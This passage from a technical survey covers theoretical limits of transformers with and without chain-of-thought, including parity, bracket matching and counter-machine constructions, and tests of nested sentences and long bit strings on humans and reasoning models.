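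Without writing out intermediate steps, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, unless TC0 equals NC1. With these steps, five layers with five heads each and a fixed width are enough, though the weights may still grow polynomially with the maximum length. Feng and colleagues also showed that a recurrent network of constant size can't solve the task with the same steps. Copying a long expression requires access to all of it, which attention provides, but a small recurrent state can't store the whole expression.

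All this copying makes the chain long. For an expression with $k$ numbers and no brackets, the chain has $(k-1)^2$ symbols, not counting equals signs, which is 196 for 15 numbers. In experiments on arithmetic, linear equations and two other tasks, transformers that answered directly mostly scored below 60 per cent, while those trained on chains learned the tasks. Chains helped less with longer inputs. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) reports that the arithmetic networks generalised only from 15 numbers to 18.

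### How power grows with the number of steps

The length of the chain limits what a transformer can compute, much as running time limits an ordinary computer. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the following results for transformers with logarithmic precision.

| Tokens written on an input of length $n$ | What transformers can recognise |
|---|---|
| None | Only languages in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Only languages that a Turing machine can recognise with about $\log n$ memory |
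| About $n$ | All regular languages and everything a Turing machine decides in linear time, but nothing that needs more than linear memory |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the positive results, each written token records one step of a Turing machine: its new state, the symbols it wrote and how its heads moved. No token stores the tape, so to read the symbol under a head, the network adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, then finds the most recent token that recorded a write there. This construction requires averaging hard attention, a strict causal mask and a form of layer normalisation that can act on part of a vector.

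A pass affects later passes only through the token it writes, so a machine that simulates the transformer only has to store the written tokens and about $\log n$ bits of working memory. Running time is also limited. With $n$ written tokens, each pass looks back over at most $2n$ positions, so the whole run takes roughly $n^2$ operations. A linear chain therefore can't recognise every context-free language unless roughly $n^2$ time is enough to recognise them all. The classical fast method takes as long as multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, which is slower than $n^2$ time. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem for which a logarithmic chain helps.

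Chains also help at lower precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that without a chain, transformers with a fixed number of bits per number can solve only problems in AC0. With a chain of $T$ tokens and a width of about $\log n$, they can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with $T$ gates can solve, by writing out the gates' values in order. Parity needs only a few gates per input bit, so a chain of linear length is again enough.

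### Counting down by twos

These simulations of Turing machines need sharp attention, because the network has to pick out the one position that holds the right symbol. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) avoid this by having the network imitate a *counter machine*, which has no tape, only a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Soft attention is good at counting, and Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that counter machines can compute anything a Turing machine can.

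Their machine for parity starts a counter at the number of ones and repeatedly subtracts two. Each written token stands for one subtraction, so the counter's value is the number of ones in the input minus twice the number of tokens written. The network writes another token while the value is positive, and accepts if it reaches zero. With four ones, it writes two of these tokens and accepts. On the input 1011, the value goes from 3 to 1 to −1, no rule applies, and the network rejects.

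At each step the network only counts and never looks up a particular input bit, so each step can be written as a C-RASP program, even though no C-RASP program computes parity without a chain. Jiang and colleagues could therefore extend the length guarantee of Huang and colleagues to chains. If an idealised learner is given correct chains for all inputs up to some sufficient length, it picks a network that is correct at every length. The guarantee applies to transformers that multiply their attention scores by $\log n$ and may use step functions, both of which are excluded by the assumptions of Hahn's lemma.

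Counting alone handles languages in which order doesn't matter, such as parity, and languages whose letters come in fixed blocks, such as a's followed by b's. It fails on palindromes, because any language that a C-RASP program recognises with a chain of intermediate steps must, when cut off at length $n$, have an automaton whose size is polynomial in $n$. For two-letter palindromes of length 40, an automaton needs a separate state for each of the 1,048,576 possible first halves.

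To cover all languages, Jiang and colleagues added a relative positional encoding, a fixed rule for which pairs of positions a head favours. The network first writes filler tokens until the total length, read as a binary number, encodes where a given letter occurs in the input. It repeats this for each letter and then runs a counter machine on the results. This proves that softmax transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, but the amount of filler is impractical. An input of 10 letters needs a total length of at least 2,048 tokens, and one of 20 letters needs more than two million.

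Experiments matched the predicted role of relative positional encoding. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising prime numbers, with inputs up to length 100, and tested them up to length 300. When numbers were written as rows of identical letters, the networks scored at least 99.7 per cent on every test without any positional encoding. When numbers were written in binary, they scored 100 per cent with the relative encoding, but without it they scored at most 0.4 per cent on longer inputs.

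### Low precision and summaries

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, keep the chain short by letting the network grow. Their transformers simulate a Turing machine with a number of tokens proportional to its running time plus the input length. The depth and width grow logarithmically with the longest run the network must handle, so this is not a fixed transformer either.

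In the hard attention version, every activation is −1, 0 or 1, and the network stores positions as binary digits. About 20 digits are enough for a million tokens. The gap between the best attention score and the next one therefore shrinks only slowly as the chain grows, and multiplying the scores by a moderate factor makes soft attention behave almost like hard attention. After each attention layer, an extra feed-forward step rounds any value within a quarter of −1, 0 or 1 to that number, which stops errors from building up. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that the common 16-bit format bfloat16 would be precise enough for about $10^{38}$ tokens.

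In a *summarised* chain, the model occasionally writes down the current state of its calculation, discards everything before it, and continues from the summary. The size of the network then depends on how much memory the calculation needs, not on how long it runs.

Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure for Sudoku. Six-layer networks learned it with summaries. Without summaries, networks of the same size did badly on long chains when trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens. Two extra layers fixed this, but 32-bit arithmetic made almost no difference, which fits their theory better than the earlier constructions that relied on high precision. A larger network with summaries, trained on puzzles whose full chains took at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took one to nine million tokens each. Sudoku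 suits this method because a summary of the search never needs to grow much as the search goes on.

### The shortest possible chain for parity

Writing out the running parities takes one token per input bit. Amiri and colleagues proved that, with hard attention, the length of any chain that computes parity must grow at least in proportion to $n$. The bound holds for any bounded number of layers and heads, even if the set of possible tokens grows with $n$.

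The argument is simplest for one layer and one head. The network writes its first token at the last input position, so fixing the last bit fixes the head's query. As in the earlier argument for a single head, fixing at most one more bit then determines which position the head copies from, and therefore the first token. That token determines the next query, and fixing at most one more bit determines the second token. Continuing in this way, at most $M + 1$ fixed bits determine all $M$ tokens, including the answer. If any bit is still free, flipping it changes the parity but not the answer, so the network can compute parity only if $M$ is at least $n - 1$.

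The network can meet this bound with a small change to the running parities. It starts from the last bit and combines it with the others in turn, so on 1011 it writes 0, 0, 1. With $H$ heads, each token can depend on $H$ new bits, and the bound becomes $(n-1)/H$.

With several layers, a head may copy a vector that already depends on many bits. Amiri and colleagues therefore first apply the restriction described earlier, which can leave 90 per cent of the bits free while every activation computed over the input depends on at most $c$ of them. Forcing one head's choice then requires fixing at most $c$ bits, and forcing one written token requires fixing at most $cHL$. If the chain has $M$ tokens and $cHLM$ is less than $0.9n$, some bit remains free and the network gets some string wrong. As in Hahn's theorem, $c$ is too large for the bound to give a useful minimum length.

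In experiments with soft attention on strings of up to 500 bits, trained two-layer networks with two heads per layer still succeeded when the chain contained only every second or third running parity, but failed when it left out many more.

The proof also shows that hard attention needs no chain for regular languages in AC0, and a chain of at least linear length for all other regular languages. Amiri and colleagues found linear lower bounds for the middle digit of a product and the median of a list as well. For multiplication, the best chain they constructed has length about $n \log n$.

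The content of the tokens also matters. If the network may write only dots before its answer, the number of dots it needs to compute the parity of $n$ bits grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. About $2^n$ dots are enough, because the network can use each one to compare the input with a different bit string, but that is about a million dots for 20 bits.

These bounds apply to hard attention in the worst case. Soft attention with growing precision can compute parity without a chain, as the four-layer network does, though nobody has shown that training can produce such a network. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model of transformers has chains for these tasks that are both much shorter and learnable.

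### Learning from written steps

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, showed that intermediate steps can also make training much easier. In their version of parity, the answer depends on only $k$ of the $d$ input bits, and the learner isn't told which. With 32 relevant bits out of 64, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible sets of relevant bits.

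If the training signal is only the error in the final answer, the average gradient is nearly the same whichever set of bits is correct, because the parities of any two different sets agree on half of all inputs. Kim and Suzuki proved that when $k$ grows in proportion to $d$, a learner with slightly inaccurate gradients needs a very large number of steps to do noticeably better than always answering 0, which is halfway between the two labels. The inaccuracies in this theorem are the worst possible ones, not typical random noise.

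Their chain arranges the relevant bits, written as +1 and −1, in a tree. It multiplies them in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on, for $k - 1$ steps. At each step a head averages earlier values, and a fixed function turns an average of two values into their product. The network only has to learn which two positions to read at each step.

Attention starts out uniform, so the first gradient compares the correct value at each step with the products of all pairs of earlier values. The right pair's product always equals the correct value. Any other pair's product matches it only about half the time, so their correlation is close to zero when there are enough examples. With somewhat more than $d^2$ examples, the right pairs stand out, and a single gradient update is enough. This result assumes *teacher forcing*, in which the network gets the correct earlier steps during training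 instead of its own.

Without teacher forcing, mistakes in early steps corrupt the later ones. Kim and Suzuki added a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones work. The network then learns one level of the tree per update, so 32 bits take five updates. In experiments with 64-bit inputs and 100,000 examples, networks with teacher forcing or the filter solved the task. Networks trained only on final answers failed, as did networks trained on the whole chain without either aid.

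The theorem covers only the case where someone supplies the tree and the correct value at every step, the attention scores depend only on position, and the feed-forward function is fixed in advance. Each position also has its own code, so training at one input length teaches the network nothing about longer inputs. The theorem also does not cover ordinary parity, which has no hidden set of bits to find. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent with teacher forcing teaches a one-layer transformer to compute the parity of the whole string. A network trained only on the "even pairs" task, which amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols match, can also compute parity without further training if it runs repeatedly on its own output, because each step of running parity requires comparing two symbols.

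### Adding a recurrent layer

A chain of thought gives a transformer a state that changes with every symbol, which recurrent networks have by design. Some recent language models, such as Qwen3-Next, combine attention with a linear recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size table of numbers and updates it at each token.

*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) compares DeltaNet and attention layers on a task that needs both. The input is a bit string followed by the address of one of its bits, and the network must decide whether that bit differs from the parity of the whole string. For 1011 and address 2, the bit is 0 and the parity is 1, so the answer is yes. The network's numbers have a fixed number of bits, although temporary sums inside an operation may use more.

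| Layers in the network | What the task requires |
|---|---|
| One recurrent and two attention layers | No written tokens |
| Attention only | A chain at least as long as some power of $n$ |
| Recurrence only | At least $n - 1$ bits of state, however long the chain |

In the hybrid, the recurrent layer tracks the parity, one attention layer finds the address and another fetches the bit. The gates in this kind of recurrent layer can shrink the state but can't reverse its sign in one update, so Steifer writes every bit as two tokens. The pair for a 1 swaps the states for "even" and "odd", and the pair for a 0 leaves them unchanged.

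The lower bound for attention alone extends the limits on short chains to soft attention at fixed precision. With rounded weights, a head can give nonzero weight to only a bounded number of positions, so it can't count, and an AC0 circuit can simulate each pass. There are $g^S$ possible chains of $S$ tokens drawn from $g$ symbols, so a circuit that checks them all in parallel has about $g^S$ times polynomially many gates. At a fixed depth $\delta$, parity needs about $2^{n^{1/(\delta-1)}}$ gates, so $S$ must be at least about $n^{1/(\delta-1)}$. This is much weaker than the linear bound for hard attention. At depth 11, it gives only about four tokens for a million bits, ignoring constant factors.

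The recurrent network is limited by memory because it reads the string before the address, so its state has to hold the answer for every possible address. Strings of length $n$ produce at least $2^{n-1}$ different lists of answers, so the state needs at least $n - 1$ bits. Writing more tokens afterwards can't recover information the state has already lost.

The hybrid result is a construction that uses a separate network for each input length, and the networks' width grows like $\log n$. It shows that such networks exist, but Steifer did not train any.

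## What the limits mean for natural language and current models

Hahn's 2019 theorems are asymptotic, and a real model may have enough layers and heads to handle ordinary sentences, so Hahn did not treat them as conclusive evidence against practical language systems. Hahn also suggested that transformers might model language well despite the limits because people find deep nesting hard to process and may use recursion only in restricted ways. Collections of text show how deeply people nest clauses, and experiments on readers show how well they process the nesting.

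### Nesting depth in sentences

*Centre-embedding*, in which one clause interrupts another, is the kind of nesting that resembles brackets. In "The key that the guard that the prince hired dropped vanished", three nouns come first and their verbs follow in reverse order, as in "([{}])". A reader has to remember "key" and "guard" until their verbs arrive. Clauses can also nest at the end of a sentence, as in "The prince hired the guard that dropped the key that opened the gate". This sentence is nested just as deeply, but no noun has to wait for its verb, so a fixed amount of memory is enough however long the chain gets.

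Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 real examples with more than one level of centre-embedding, from seven European languages including Latin and Finnish. The deepest written examples had three levels, and multiple centre-embedding was practically absent from speech. The textbook type, "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", did not occur. Karlsson thinks that multiple centre-embedding arose with writing, in the elaborate prose of authors such as Aristotle and Cicero.

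The collection is small, though. Even if it were a random sample, finding no fourth level among 119 cases would only suggest that fewer than about one in forty such sentences reach one. All seven languages are also European, and a corpus study in *The Nature and Evolution of Center-Embedding* found centre-embedding to be more common in languages that put the verb last. That finding is about frequency and doesn't show whether centre-embedding goes deeper in those languages.

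In *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings*, a much larger study than Karlsson's, Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) used software to parse about 536 million sentences in 17 languages. They found no depth at which embedding abruptly stops, and most of the languages had sentences with depths of up to 20. Among sentences with many clauses, they found no clear bias against deep embedding. These results may not contradict Karlsson's, because they counted clauses at the end of a sentence together with clauses in the middle. Some of their deepest cases also came from garbled text, such as badly processed tables.

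Clauses at the end of a sentence can nest deeper than Karlsson's three levels, but deeper nesting quickly becomes rare. According to *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, each level is about seven times rarer than the one before, down to the fourth or fifth, so a fourth level is about 340 times rarer than a first.

The large study doesn't show that people write deep centre-embeddings, and Karlsson's limit of three remains a fair description of ordinary use in the languages he studied. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) relies on this limit to treat bracket strings of depth 3 as a model of clause nesting in European languages. Yao and colleagues' layered bracket network needs only four layers for that depth.

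### Readers and models on nested sentences

People do badly even at two levels of nesting. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked native English speakers questions about sentences like "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", such as "Who did the student like?" The participants answered only 32.3 per cent correctly. On the same questions, GPT-4.1 scored 90 per cent, and GPT-5 and o3 scored 98 per cent.

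The comparison favours the models, because they received the whole sentence at once, while the human readers saw one word at a time, at two words per second, and had five seconds to answer. Still, a model that handles two levels of nesting almost perfectly does better than people reading under those conditions. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) likewise reports that a large model outperformed people on almost all the nested structures tested for subject-verb agreement.

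Readers can also lose track of nesting without noticing. "The cake that the baker that the school hired was delicious" sounds acceptable to many people, although "baker" has no verb. Huang and Phillips found a similar illusion in Mandarin, where the missing item is a noun phrase (*When missing NPs make double center-embedding sentences acceptable*).

None of this proves that human grammar has a depth limit. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) gives the usual reply from linguists, who distinguish what speakers know (competence) from what they manage in practice (performance). On this view, the grammar allows any depth, but speakers run out of memory and time. This would explain why the difficulty grows gradually with each level and shrinks when the innermost noun is a pronoun. The paper adds that language models show no sign of this distinction,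 since there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change their behaviour on centre-embedding.

Newer evidence weighs against that last claim. Many recent models can use a chain of thought, which their makers call reasoning or thinking. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested three such models with thinking on and off, on 360 sentences with one to six levels of centre-embedding. Half were plausible, and the rest had the same structure but described odd events, such as a mailman seating a waiter. The table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the easiest questions, which ask who did what to whom.

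| Levels of embedding | Plausible, no thinking | Odd, no thinking | Plausible, thinking | Odd, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

When the model answered without thinking, its accuracy at six levels of nesting was almost 38 points lower on the odd sentences than on the plausible ones. The nesting is identical, so the difference must come from the words. The model was probably guessing from what usually happens, so the odd sentences are the better test of whether it tracks structure. Its score on those sentences more than doubled with thinking, so extra working space matters a great deal to this model.

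Even with thinking, Claude scored only around 60 per cent at six levels on the hardest questions, which were about chains of cause and effect. On some simple questions, such as how many characters a sentence mentions, it did worse with thinking than without.

Hahn's theorems can't explain these failures, because six levels is a fixed depth, and a seven-layer transformer with hard attention can match brackets at that depth in strings of any length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is limited here by something about what it learned.

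### Long strings of bits and brackets

Parity and bracket strings have no meaning that could help a model. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are openly available, have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and write out their reasoning. The tasks were parity, matching three types of bracket, adding a list of numbers, and finding the number at a given place in a list. Each task had 100 random problems at each of twelve lengths from 2 to 500.

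On all four tasks, accuracy fell with length $n$ roughly as

$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

$p_0$ is the accuracy on very short problems, $p_\infty$ is the level at which it settles on very long ones, and $\nu$ is the length scale of the decline. For addition, $\nu$ was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, and doubling the number of parameters multiplied $\nu$ by about 1.6. Larger models also stayed accurate on longer inputs for parity and brackets, but $\nu$ grew more slowly than model size. On long bracket strings, the larger models' accuracy fell close to chance, and the smaller models often reached the 75,000-token limit without answering.

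Looking up a number in a list also got harder with length, although in theory it is an easy task. A general decline with length is therefore not evidence that a model has hit a limit specific to parity or nesting.

In *Reasoning About Reasoning* (2026), Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, on majority. They used lists of 5 to 101 bits in which the numbers of ones and zeros differed by one, the hardest case. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 soon fell to guessing as the lists grew. With reasoning on, even at the lowest setting, it was nearly perfect at every length, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the length of the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning can't be switched off completely, also fell to guessing on its smallest budget of 128 tokens. With a free budget, it used 8,000 to 9,000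 tokens on 101 bits and was still right only about 75 per cent of the time on the longer lists.

Models show the same split when they have to follow a chain of facts. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could decide from a list of equalities (a = b, b = c and so on) whether two variables must be equal. Models without reasoning failed, and the hardest problems for them were those with just about enough equalities to link all the variables into one group. Reasoning models did much better but not perfectly, and they struggled most when the connections between variables formed the longest chains.

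### Other causes of the same errors

A wrong answer on parity may originate in the tokeniser, a separate program that cuts text into chunks called *tokens* before it reaches the model. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes splits 1010110 into 101, 011 and 0. To compute the parity, the model must have learned how many ones each chunk contains. These counts are easy to store, but predicting ordinary text rarely requires them. Tokenisers may also merge neighbouring brackets such as "[]".

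The theorems still hold when a tokeniser groups bits into chunks. Chunks of three turn a string of $n$ bits into about $n/3$ symbols from a larger alphabet, and changing one symbol can still change the answer. But chunking makes errors at a given length hard to interpret. Laber and colleagues gave their models unbroken bit strings. Their largest model descends from Llama and the four smaller ones from Qwen, which has a different tokeniser, and they name this as a possible confound in their comparison of model sizes. Tomlinson and colleagues put commas between the bits, so tokenisation is a much less likely reason for GPT-5.2's failure without reasoning.

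Another cause is the occasional slip in a long chain of steps. Suppose that a model writes running parities and gets each step wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. One slip reverses the final answer and a second slip restores it, so the chance of a correct answer is

$$\frac12 + \frac12(1-2\varepsilon)^n$$

With one slip per thousand steps, the formula gives 91 per cent for 100 bits and 68 per cent for 500. It has the same shape as the curve that Laber and colleagues fitted, with a length scale of about $1/(2\varepsilon)$, or 500 bits in this example. A model that follows the right method but occasionally slips would therefore be expected to show exponential decline, even without a limit on what the architecture can express.

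A test's design can also mislead, usually by making the task too easy. Laber and colleagues made invalid bracket strings by deleting one bracket from a valid string. This always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a counter can reject the string without matching bracket types. It also leaves an odd number of brackets, though they report evidence that the models didn't use odd length as a shortcut. Altabaa and colleagues avoid the problem by using only valid strings and asking, after every symbol, for the full set of symbols that can legally come next.

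The strings in the DeepSeek tests were also very different from anything in human language. Under the rule Laber and colleagues used to generate them, a string of 500 brackets typically reaches a nesting depth of about 80.

### From a theorem to a trained model

Most of the limits on fixed transformers concern a single pass through the network. For a model that writes intermediate steps, they become lower bounds on the number of steps, such as the linear chain that hard attention needs for parity. Tomlinson and colleagues proved a bound of the same kind for majority, using the bounded attention prefix oracles described earlier. GPT-5.2's token counts are consistent with this bound but are only weak evidence for it, because a model that counts the bits one by one would produce the same pattern regardless of the bound.

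A model that can run code avoids even these requirements, since a one-line program computes parity at any length. But the model must still pass the input to the program correctly. If it has to retype the string, it must copy it accurately, and small transformers failed to generalise to longer inputs when copying strings with repeated symbols. This problem does not arise if the program can read the string from a file. Whether a limit applies to a product therefore depends on how the product gets its data as well as on its network.

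A proof that transformers can compute a function does not show that a particular trained model computes it. One attention head that returns the fraction of ones is enough to decide majority at every length, and small transformers learn the task. Yet GPT-5.2 without reasoning guessed on lists of 101 bits. In the hardest lists of that length, the fraction is 50/101 or 51/101, so the head's output would differ from one half by only about 0.005, and GPT-5.2's training need not have produced a head that precise.

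Models also do not always write the steps that they could write. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to use its visible answer to count the ones, one bit at a time. It often declined to list the steps or jumped straight to a wrong total. Training can change such habits. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whose chains of thought on parity were much shorter and more regular than those of the newer, larger Qwen3-32B.

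A failure at one length also does not confirm a theorem about all lengths. Hahn's proof for hard attention guarantees failure on parity only at lengths far beyond any real input, so a model that fails at 100 bits must have failed for a more ordinary reason. For the same reason, a model that succeeds at 500 bits does not contradict the proof.

Patterns across tasks are better evidence than single failures. If a theory predicts that parity is hard and majority easy, one should test both on the same models, at the same lengths and in the same format. The predictions of Huang and colleagues held up in such a test on small networks. The results for GPT-5.2 fit less well, because it failed on majority, which their theory predicts is easy.

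It is often impossible to test a single pass in commercial models, because the experimenter must be able to turn off all hidden reasoning. Tomlinson and colleagues left out Claude models because the interface offered no way to do this and didn't report the number of reasoning tokens. Amouyal and colleagues couldn't turn off thinking in OpenAI's reasoning models either, so they compared low with high effort. GPT-5's 98 per cent score on nested sentences is therefore not evidence about a single pass.

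### Whether to change the architecture

Some researchers see the limits as a reason to build something other than a plain transformer, partly because long chains of thought take so much computation. If the chain must grow in proportion to the input, the total work grows at least with the square of the input length. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that shortening the chains can't solve this for tasks such as majority, because any fixed number of tokens fails once the input is long enough. They suggest using tools or *looped transformers*, which pass the data through the same layers repeatedly without writing tokens.

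Recurrence is the other main proposal, because one bit of state is enough to compute parity at every length. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) sets a demanding goal for such designs, which must learn the rule for 30 types of bracket nested up to five deep from strings of at most 40 symbols and then apply it to strings of up to 2,560. A recurrent state of fixed size can't store a long string for later lookup, so hybrids with a few recurrent layers are more attractive than purely recurrent networks.

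The opposing view is that the limits matter little in practice. People rarely centre-embed beyond three levels, good models handle two levels almost perfectly, and GPT-5.2 needed only a little reasoning to solve the hardest majority problems up to 101 bits. When inputs are long and the answer must be exact, a model can call a program that is faster and more reliable than any neural network. On this view, a new architecture that computes parity in one pass would solve a problem that few users have, and it might do worse on the tasks they care about. Yao and colleagues' position encoding is a small example of this trade-off, as it was best for brackets but worse for English.

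For ordinary prose, the sceptics have the stronger argument, because no evidence on sentence structure suggests that people write, or readers expect, nesting that a fixed transformer can't handle. The case for change is stronger for long logs, program code and formulas, where one wrong symbol can matter and nesting has no natural limit. Even there, the main complaint is about compute and reliability, since writing out intermediate steps already removes the theoretical barrier.

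Making models larger may not alone reduce the number of tokens they need. Laber and colleagues found that larger DeepSeek models solved longer problems but, with at most a weak exception on parity, didn't use fewer tokens to reach correct answers. Writing more steps doesn't always improve accuracy much. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of reliability, Claude Opus 5.5 used an average of about 250 thinking tokens at low effort and 5,160 at maximum effort, but its score for repeated success on mathematics problems rose only from 72.8 to 75.2 per cent. Those problems don't test parity, but the results suggest that a shortage of steps is no longer the main source of error in at least some current models, and neither recurrence nor extra depth is an obvious remedy for the remaining errors.
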